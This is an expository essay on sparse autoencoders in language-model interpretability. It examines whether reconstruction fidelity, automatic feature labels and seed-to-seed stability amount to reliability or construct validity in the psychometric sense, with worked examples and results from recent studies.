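# Reconstruction Fidelity and Construct Validity in Sparse Feature Dictionaries

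## Sparse dictionaries, and the difference between reliability and validity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a big learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how such models compute their outputs. They call each learned direction, together with its strength on a particular input, a feature. Many features seem to stand for something a person could name, such as text in French or legal terminology, so a person or another language model labels each one. People then tend to rely on the label. For example, a safety team that has found a feature labeled "deception" will want to watch when it activates.

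A label of this kind is a claim about what a number measures. Psychologists make the same kind of claim when they read a test score as intelligence or anxiety. They check whether the score is reliable, meaning that it comes out the same on a second try, and whether it is valid, meaning that it measures the attribute it is named after. SAE training optimises reconstruction, which is how closely the weighted sum of directions matches the original activity, and does not directly target either property. Much work with SAEs relies on the hope that good reconstruction will also produce meaningful features.

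### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In some parts of the model, each number is the output of one neuron. The simplest way to interpret the vector there would be to find out what makes each neuron respond.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

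The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit many more that are nearly perpendicular. If two properties with unit directions $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ are present with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, the activation vector is $a_1\mathbf{f}_1 + a_2\mathbf{f}_2$, and projecting it onto $\mathbf{f}_1$ to read off the first property gives $a_1 + a_2(\mathbf{f}_1\cdot\mathbf{f}_2)$. The second term is interference, which is small when the directions are nearly perpendicular and zero when the second property is absent. Superposition therefore works well only if most properties are absent from most inputs, which is plausible for language, since few sentences contain both Korean and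 an HTTP request. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) concludes that if activation vectors are sparse sums like this, finding the directions is the same task as sparse dictionary learning, a problem long studied in neuroscience and signal processing.

Large models may not work this way, although the idea is popular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis and note that a polysemantic neuron does not prove it. Bricken and colleagues show why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text always has exactly one of four equally common properties, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for the first property only, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses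 among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss, for a reason unrelated to superposition.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

People who train an SAE take the sparse sum for granted and look for its terms. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the network has two steps:

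$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

- $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, with $n$ entries.
- $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder, a matrix of $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$ is a vector of $m$ learned offsets. The dictionary size $m$ is usually many times larger than $n$.
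- $f$ is a function that sets many entries to zero. In the original design it is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.
- $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of feature activations. Its entry $z_j$ tells how strongly feature $j$ fires on this token.
- $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder. Its column $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is another learned offset, with $n$ entries.
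- $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, the sum of the active directions weighted by their activations, plus the offset.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over a large sample of activation vectors. The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second, $\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations, and the positive constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error.

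Ideally, training would penalise L0, the number of features active on an input. But the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, and researchers penalise the sum of activations instead. This penalty can fall without the features becoming any sparser. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active features unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing each direction at length one. Shrinkage, the penalty's tendency to lower activations even where a feature is plainly present, is harder to remove, and newer designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ activations per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a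 threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

Bricken and colleagues trained the dictionary they studied most closely on 8 billion activation vectors, to decompose the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Korznikov and colleagues used a dictionary of 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

Neither term of the loss measures whether the learned directions match concepts. Korznikov and colleagues call it a fundamental premise of SAEs that these directions will nonetheless line up with the model's own features and with meaningful concepts. This premise is empirical and can fail. On synthetic data, three of the four designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, the directions used to generate the data.

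### How a feature gets its label

A newly trained dictionary is a list of unlabeled directions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put the typical size at 16,384 to 262,144 features, which is too many to label by hand, so language models label most of them. The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and graded descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2.

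Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a version for SAEs. They run the model over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they then pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which the feature is active and how strongly, and ask a language model for a short description of what the excerpts have in common. One feature fires in phrases about returning, circling back and being forced to retreat, and the language model described it as covering prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal. A language model acting as scorer is then given the description and a set of excerpts, and predicts from the description alone where the feature fires. The autointerpretation score measures how well it does this.

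The scorer's task can be set in several ways. In simulation, the original method, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. In detection, it predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens are highlighted, and the scorer predicts whether they are the ones on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues observe that a description that names the right tokens but omits the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

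The choice of excerpts matters at least as much. Early work relied on the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and Paulo and colleagues found that these give specific labels that fit the top of the activation range but miss the rest. Sampling evenly from the whole range can produce labels too vague to mean anything. Bricken and colleagues had already warned that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their top examples. Even a good feature is less specific at lower activations. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the activation is high and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active.

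*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two open models from different companies, which write feature descriptions and test each other's. The writer gets up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. The tester rates up to 50 excerpts where the feature fires and 50 random ones where it does not. The score is the AUROC, the chance that an excerpt where the feature fires gets a higher rating than one where it does not (0.5 is guesswork). A harder variant replaces the random excerpts with ones where the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires. This is a sensible addition, because telling chemistry from physics takes more understanding of a label than telling chemistry from random web text.

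Labels for neurons are mostly poor. OpenAI found that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and warned that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and might do badly on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the most confident of these labels more strictly, by checking whether each neuron fires on all the strings its label covers and on no others, and found high error rates. SAE features do better. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one of the researchers graded features and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, and the median interval of a feature's activation range scored 12. But *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that a feature label's score is still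 an indirect measurement, which changes with how the label was made.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory starts from the plain fact that the same test, given twice to the same person, rarely yields the same number. The classical model, as the Research Methods Knowledge Base, an online textbook, presents it, splits an observed score into two parts:

$$X = T + E$$

$X$ is the observed score, $T$ the true score and $E$ the error. The usual assumption is that errors average out to zero and have no correlation with true scores, in which case the variances add up as well, and reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

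$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If scores have a variance of 100 and error accounts for 20 of it, reliability is 0.8. We can't observe $T$, but we can estimate this ratio from two measurements, $X_1 = T + E_1$ and $X_2 = T + E_2$, whose errors are unrelated and have equal variance. The measurements share only $T$, so their covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ and their correlation is $\rho$. In test-retest reliability, the second measurement is the same test at a later date. This requires an attribute that should stay stable in the meantime; Texas State University's *Psychological Measurement* gives intelligence as the example. The second measurement can also be another version of the test that the same people take in the same period, which UConn's *Reliability* calls the parallel-form method.

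A "true" score $T$ is only the average a person would get over endless repetitions of a particular measurement, which may not measure the quantity of interest. Suppose a man wants to track his body fat and steps on the bathroom scale every morning. Repeated readings agree to within a hundred grams, so the scale's reliability is close to perfect. But it measures weight, so it gives a muscular rower a higher reading than a lighter man with a paunch. Averaging a thousand readings would estimate $T$ more precisely, but $T$ would still be the man's weight rather than his body fat.

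A laboratory can check body fat directly, but there is no such check for intelligence, anxiety or deception. Psychologists call an attribute they must infer from scores a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct, though theorists disagree about what that requires. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies these ideas to tests of AI behaviour, gives the example of a sycophancy test that actually measures politeness. Such a test could be reliable, giving the same result under every rewording and random seed, without being a valid measure of sycophancy.

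Reliability does put a ceiling on the evidence for validity. If the error in $X$ has no correlation with some other measure $Y$, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(X, Y) = \sqrt{\rho}\;\mathrm{corr}(T, Y)$$

and a score with reliability 0.64 cannot correlate above 0.8 with anything, however apt it is. A noisy measure may thus look less valid than it is. The reverse inference is not available, as the bathroom scale shows.

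Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that reliability and validity lie on a continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Most real comparisons fall in between. For example, the correlation between two halves of one test is a little closer to validity than an immediate retest is, because the items in the two halves are not quite identical.

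This yardstick is useful for feature labels. Scoring a label twice with the same scorer and fresh excerpts is close to the reliability end. Using a scorer from another company moves the comparison somewhat toward validity, but probably less than it seems, since both scorers are language models that read the same description and learned from similar text. Comparing the feature with human annotations of the concept moves it further, as does checking what the model writes when someone amplifies the feature. Kim and colleagues have three language models describe each feature independently and take their agreement as a proxy for reliability, which is about the right word by Campbell and Fiske's definition. They concede that the agreement may reflect shared biases, and add three different scores as a further check.

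### Three objects of measurement

It makes little sense to call SAEs reliable or valid in general, because the research involves three different things that can have either property.

| Object | Is it reliable? | Is it valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary | Does a second training run with a different random seed arrive at the same features? | Do its directions match units that the model itself computes with? |
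| A single feature with its label | Do other excerpts, or another labeller, lead to the same description? | Does the feature track the concept in the label, and leave neighbouring concepts alone? |
| The benchmark score used to grade dictionaries | Does the same dictionary get the same grade when someone reruns the benchmark? | Do dictionaries with better features get higher grades? |

The middle row leaves out simple retesting. A feature's activation on a fixed input is deterministic, so retesting would always give a reliability of 1, which is uninformative. To assess reliability, a researcher has to vary a condition that should not matter, such as the choice of excerpts, the labeller or the training seed.

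The three can also fail separately. Kim and colleagues built the DECODE system around this problem, because a low autointerpretation score does not show whether the dictionary or the labeller is at fault. The feature may fire on unrelated pieces of text, so that no label would help. Or it may follow a clear pattern that the labeller missed, such as a common word ending or the topic of the passage, and then a better prompt would raise the score without any change to the dictionary.

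In the opposite case, every score is good but the dictionary is still wrong. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that divide one concept along an arbitrary line, such as two that each fire on some mathematical terms, with no discernible reason why a term activates one and not the other. Each looks coherent alone, so a test that evaluates features one at a time will pass both. Someone who uses one of them to detect mathematics will then miss the terms that activate only the other.

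A benchmark requires further choices because it has to combine thousands of such scores into one grade. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports separate averages for the 100 features whose removal does the most damage and for 100 random ones, which is prudent because the two groups may not be equally easy to describe. Two laboratories can grade the same dictionary differently if they sample different features or use different labellers. If they agree on both choices, their grades will match much more closely, but this agreement will not show whether a higher grade means better features.

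## What reconstruction scores measure

Designers of new SAEs have mostly aimed for better reconstruction at a given number of active features, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello observe in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). But two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well and still have different features, so good reconstruction may not bring good features. Psychologists had the same problem with their own models almost a century ago.

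### Errors in activations and errors in predictions

The most common score, explained variance, compares the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ with the original activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

The denominator is the squared error from guessing the average activation vector for every input. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one with the same error as this constant guess scores 0. A score of 0.71 means that the reconstruction's squared error is 29% of the constant guess's.

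Explained variance counts an error the same in every direction, but the language model may not. A small error along a direction that later layers depend on can change the output more than a large error elsewhere. Researchers therefore also run the model with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer and see how its predictions of the next token change. Let $L_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss after the substitution, and $L_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activations. Then

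$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

Loss recovered is 1 if substituting the reconstruction for the original activations does no harm, and 0 if it is as bad as replacing them with zeros. Zeros usually raise the loss so much that even a harmful reconstruction can score close to 1. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros, loss recovered is 98%, although an increase of 0.2 can be a serious loss of ability for a language model. Some researchers therefore report the change in loss itself.

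The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole prediction:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability the original model gives to token $t$, and $q(t)$ is the probability after the substitution. If the substitution moves probability from one wrong token to another, the loss stays the same but the divergence rises. The divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical.

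Scores for activations and for predictions can lead to different conclusions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In the smallest model, explained variance was substantial at nearly every layer and hardly changed when they doubled the number of active features from 80 to 160, whereas the model's predictions generally improved with more active features. For two of the three kinds of activation tested, substituting reconstructions for activations harmed predictions much more in layers 2 to 4 than in the layers before, a problem that explained variance alone would not have revealed.

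### Equal fit from different factors

All of these scores measure the quality of $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the sum of the active features, not of individual features. Reconstruction fidelity is therefore neither reliability nor validity. The scores cannot show whether the features are reliable, because they involve no second training run or labeller. Even if a score is very repeatable, that only makes the score reliable. The scores also cannot show whether the features are valid, because the formulas above have no term for the concepts that features might represent.

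The nearest equivalent to a reconstruction score in psychology is model fit, or how closely a statistical model reproduces the data. Researchers have long argued about fit in factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain many test scores with a few underlying factors. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) gives the example of students taking an exam with many questions. Two factors may reproduce the answers fairly well, and an analyst may decide that they are linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence.

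Suppose one student has 3 units of linguistic and 1 unit of mathematical ability. The analyst could turn both axes by 45 degrees, so that one measures overall ability and the other a leaning toward words over numbers. The same student then has $(3+1)/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ on overall ability and $(3-1)/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ on the leaning. If the analyst turns the questions' weights in the same way, the predicted answers don't change at all. In general, if $\mathbf{F}$ holds the students' factor scores and $\mathbf{\Lambda}$ the weights of the questions, then for any rotation $\mathbf{R}$

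$$\mathbf{F}\mathbf{\Lambda}^{\top} = (\mathbf{F}\mathbf{R})(\mathbf{\Lambda}\mathbf{R})^{\top}$$

The fit is identical for every choice of $\mathbf{R}$, so it cannot tell the analyst which pair of abilities the students really have.

In the 1930s, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a solution, which was to choose the rotation that leaves as many entries as possible at zero. He called the result simple structure, and later complained of "a storm of protest from the statisticians". The statisticians were right about factors that follow independent normal distributions of equal variance, because the data then look the same from every angle and can't be used to identify the right axes. But Rohe and Zeng argue that Thurstone was right about most other data, because independent variables have this symmetry only if they are normal. They show that a standard rotation method called Varimax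 can find the true axes if the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has such tails.

This is encouraging for SAEs, whose sparsity penalty serves the same purpose during training as Thurstone's criterion, and most of whose features are zero on far more than five-sixths of inputs. Independence is harder to achieve because many topics in language occur together. Text about contracts, for example, is nearly always about law.

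### A wrong dictionary that is sparser than the right one

A small example shows how serious a problem such a pair can cause. Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers. The first is 1 if the text is about law, and the second is 1 if it is about contracts. Half the texts are about neither, a quarter are about law but not contracts, and a quarter are about both, since every text about contracts is also about law. The true features are the directions $(1,0)$ for law and $(0,1)$ for contracts.

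Dictionary A contains these true features, and its encoder reads off the two numbers. Dictionary B contains $(1,0)$ and the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and its encoder computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\,x_2)$.

| Text | Share | Input | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Law without contracts | 1/4 | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
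| Contracts | 1/4 | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, √2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. On a contract, for instance, B gives $\sqrt{2} \times (1,1)/\sqrt{2} = (1,1)$. Explained variance is 1 for both, and a model that received either reconstruction would make the same predictions as with the original input, so loss recovered and KL divergence are also equal for both.

The sparsity penalty distinguishes A from B, but it favours B, the wrong one. A averages $\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 0.75$ active features per text, and B averages 0.50. The standard loss penalises the sum of activations, which averages 0.75 for A and $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\sqrt{2} \approx 0.60$ for B. B therefore has the lower training loss for any positive sparsity weight.

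B's law and contract features fail in different ways. The law feature has exactly the right direction but does not activate on contracts, which are half of all legal texts, so its correlation with the presence of law is only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. Every text that activates it is about law, so a labeller could reasonably call it "legal text", but a person who used it to search for legal text would miss every contract. Researchers call this failure feature absorption. The contract feature activates on exactly the right texts, but its direction mixes contracts with law and has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the true one. Amplifying it to make the model write about contracts would also strengthen law.

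Making the features rarer doesn't help. If legal texts were one in a million, and half of them were still about contracts, A would still use 1.5 features per legal text and B would use 1. Adding texts about contracts but not law, with input $(0,1)$, would help. B reconstructs such a text as $(1,1)$, so its error would rise and A would have the lower reconstruction error. Even then, a dictionary with room for a third feature could hold both true directions and the diagonal, and use only one feature on each text about law, contracts or both. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes this as feature composition, in which a dictionary has a feature for "red triangle" where "red" and "triangle" would do. The combined feature can give the same reconstruction with fewer active features.

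### When sparsity is enough

Theorists have found conditions under which sparsity does lead to the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise the loss under extreme sparsity, where almost no input contains more than one feature, if the dictionary is large enough and the true directions don't overlap positively. The theorem doesn't cover the legal texts above, because the contract feature always occurs with the law feature, however rare both become. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions and nobody knows how many there are. These features are the smallest set that accounts for the data, which again need not be the set the model uses.

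Nelson and colleagues use a modest definition of identifiability that doesn't mention true features. A dictionary is identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data arrive at nearly the same directions and activations, apart from their order and sign. They argue that recovering the true features requires at least this. Low reconstruction error is one of their four conditions for identifiability. The data must also cover the space densely, features that occur together must be distinct enough, and features must occur in varied enough combinations.

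They express distinctness through the restricted isometry property, a condition from the theory of compressed sensing. For a dictionary $\mathbf{D}$ and a small number $\delta$, it requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert^2 \le \lVert \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert^2$$

for every sparse list of activations $\mathbf{z}$. The condition fails if two features point in nearly the same direction, since activation could then move from one to the other with almost no effect on the sum. Nobody can check every possible combination of thousands of features, so Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations that arise from pairs of observed inputs.

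The legal texts lack varied combinations of features. The condition, which is meant to guarantee a unique answer, requires that any feature can be the only one that two inputs share. Dictionary A is the true dictionary, but it fails this condition because two texts that share its contract feature always share its law feature too. Dictionary B meets the condition because its features never fire together, even though its directions are much less distinct than A's.

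Even a fixed dictionary may not determine which features are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries and any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different features on some inputs. The theorem doesn't cover all dictionaries, but it shows that a stable dictionary and low reconstruction error don't guarantee stable activations in general.

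Reconstruction error can fail to distinguish right features from wrong ones, and it can even be lower for the wrong ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 perpendicular true features in 100 dimensions, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE limited to 5 active features. The SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features under the same limit had an error of 4.88. The SAE did better because it mixed correlated features together, so that one active feature could stand in for several that tend to appear at once. It also mixed in negative amounts of features that tend not to appear together. For example, the researchers say, a feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

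In a smaller model with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the true features, set its L0 to 1.8 when the true value was 2, and watched training move it away, so the earlier result was not a failure to find the right answer. They prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. When they set L0 to the true value, the SAE learned the true features exactly. That is a strong result in favour of sparse dictionaries, but no one knows the true value for a real language model, and they conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. If so, the usual method of comparing designs by their reconstruction error at each level of sparsity could rank a perfect dictionary below a flawed one.

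### Experiments on the link between fidelity and good features

In a harder test, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as true features and generated each activation vector as a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. Every feature was equally common in the constant setting, while frequencies in the variable setting ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, closer to the long tail that researchers find in language models. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with a dictionary of 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the input from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole. They measured recovery by each true feature's cosine similarity with the nearest learned direction.

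| Setting | Design | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none |
| Constant | TopK | not stated in the text | 99.9% |
| Variable | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7–9% |
| Variable | TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |

In the constant setting, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The variable setting is more informative because all four designs had about the same explained variance, but their recovery differed by a factor of about five, so nobody could have used explained variance to choose the best dictionary.

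In the variable setting, nearly all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. The range of frequencies explains much of this. By a simple calculation, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can get much of its score from them and approximate the rest.

The constant setting has no common features to exploit, but a large dictionary can approximate a vector well with meaningless directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting that component removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. If each of 20 such steps removes even a tenth of the remaining squared length, only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the original is left.

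Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features this way, one at a time, and they show the expected weakness. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created a larger synthetic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, in which some features are correlated and some can occur only with a more general one. Of the five designs they tested, Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. When they represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose and its recovery fell. Matryoshka SAEs had poor explained variance but the best recovery.

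However, these results don't establish that better reconstruction means worse features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark with 20 active features, the designs ranked in the same order on reconstruction and feature recovery. TopK did best, with an explained variance of 0.90 and an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between true and learned features, and Matryoshka did worst, with 0.77 and 0.31. The two studies used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery, which may be why Matryoshka did so well in one and so badly in the other. The link between reconstruction and recovery seems to depend on how the SAE is trained, so it may not hold for a new design.

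Synthetic data have a known answer, but real activations may not be sums of independent directions. Cao and colleagues compared designs on a middle layer of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of about 24,000 features. Matching Pursuit again reconstructed best, both in explained variance and in the model's loss after substitution. However, a language model that evaluated 200 random features from each dictionary judged Matching Pursuit's features less interpretable than those of the other designs, and they became less interpretable as more features were active. The team's own design, the Tree SAE, lets some features fire only when a more general parent feature does. It reconstructed better than TopK and Matryoshka and was about as interpretable as Matryoshka, so better reconstruction doesn't always make features less interpretable.

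### The case for reconstruction

Reconstruction is still useful to measure, because a dictionary that reconstructs poorly is missing information that no label can restore. Suppose a dictionary for the legal texts has only the law feature, plus a constant offset set to the average value for contracts. It explains 57% of the variance, but it cannot distinguish a contract from any other legal text. A safety team that watches for deception faces the same risk, because the signal it needs may be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

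Reconstruction error is also precise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that no other metric separated dictionaries as clearly and steadily during training as squared error. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with ones that had parts frozen at or near random values. The fully trained dictionary had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but its advantage on two other scores was significant in only 21 and 20 of them. Reconstruction error is useful for checking whether training has gone wrong or a dictionary is too small, but its precision does not show that it measures the quality of the features.

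An SAE can have a high average score and still lose a particular concept, especially a rare one. Suppose a layer has 50 active features per token, all of similar strength, and the one for deception fires on one token in 10,000. Leaving that feature out would lower explained variance by only about two millionths. A team that cares about deception would do better to measure how much the SAE's reconstruction changes the model's predictions on texts where deception matters, and to compare that with the change on ordinary text.

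## Whether the same features reappear when training is repeated

SAE training starts from random weights set by an arbitrary number called the seed. Retraining with a new seed leaves the language model unchanged, so it is the closest equivalent to a test-retest study. Changing the dictionary's width (its number of features) or the SAE design is more like giving a parallel form of a test, because the new dictionary should cover the same content with different items. A feature that reappears after these changes is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

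Studies that repeat training with a different random seed usually change very little else. Several give every run the same activations in the same order, which probably makes the features easier to match, as Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. The results of these seed studies are therefore close to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum.

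### How researchers match features

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 12 in another. Researchers pair features by direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest rule pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several features can share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

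A pair then counts as the same feature if its cosine similarity reaches a threshold, which most studies set at 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Chance matches at this level are very unlikely, since in 768 dimensions the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. But 0.7 is a loose standard for identity, because two features that both match a third at 0.7 can be perpendicular to each other.

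The share of features that match can depend heavily on the similarity threshold. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two dictionaries for the open model Qwen3-8B that were trained on different amounts of data. At a threshold of 0.3, 73% of features matched, compared with 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. There is no natural threshold. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for the similarity below which adding a feature from one dictionary to another tended to improve reconstruction, which would mean that the feature was new. That similarity was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B.

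Some studies also require the encoder directions to match, which can affect the percentage of shared features even more than the threshold does. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7. Under 2% passed when the encoder directions also had to match for the same pair of features at the same threshold. A percentage of shared features is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

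### Why one study finds 30% and another 75%

The best-known low figure is from Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which found that only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They counted a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.7 or more. The figure was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, a small open research model. Across nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

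Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured reappearance for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active on each token. They chose one as an anchor and calculated how often each of its features had a match in the other 95:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

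Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor, $\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in run $k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average of $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

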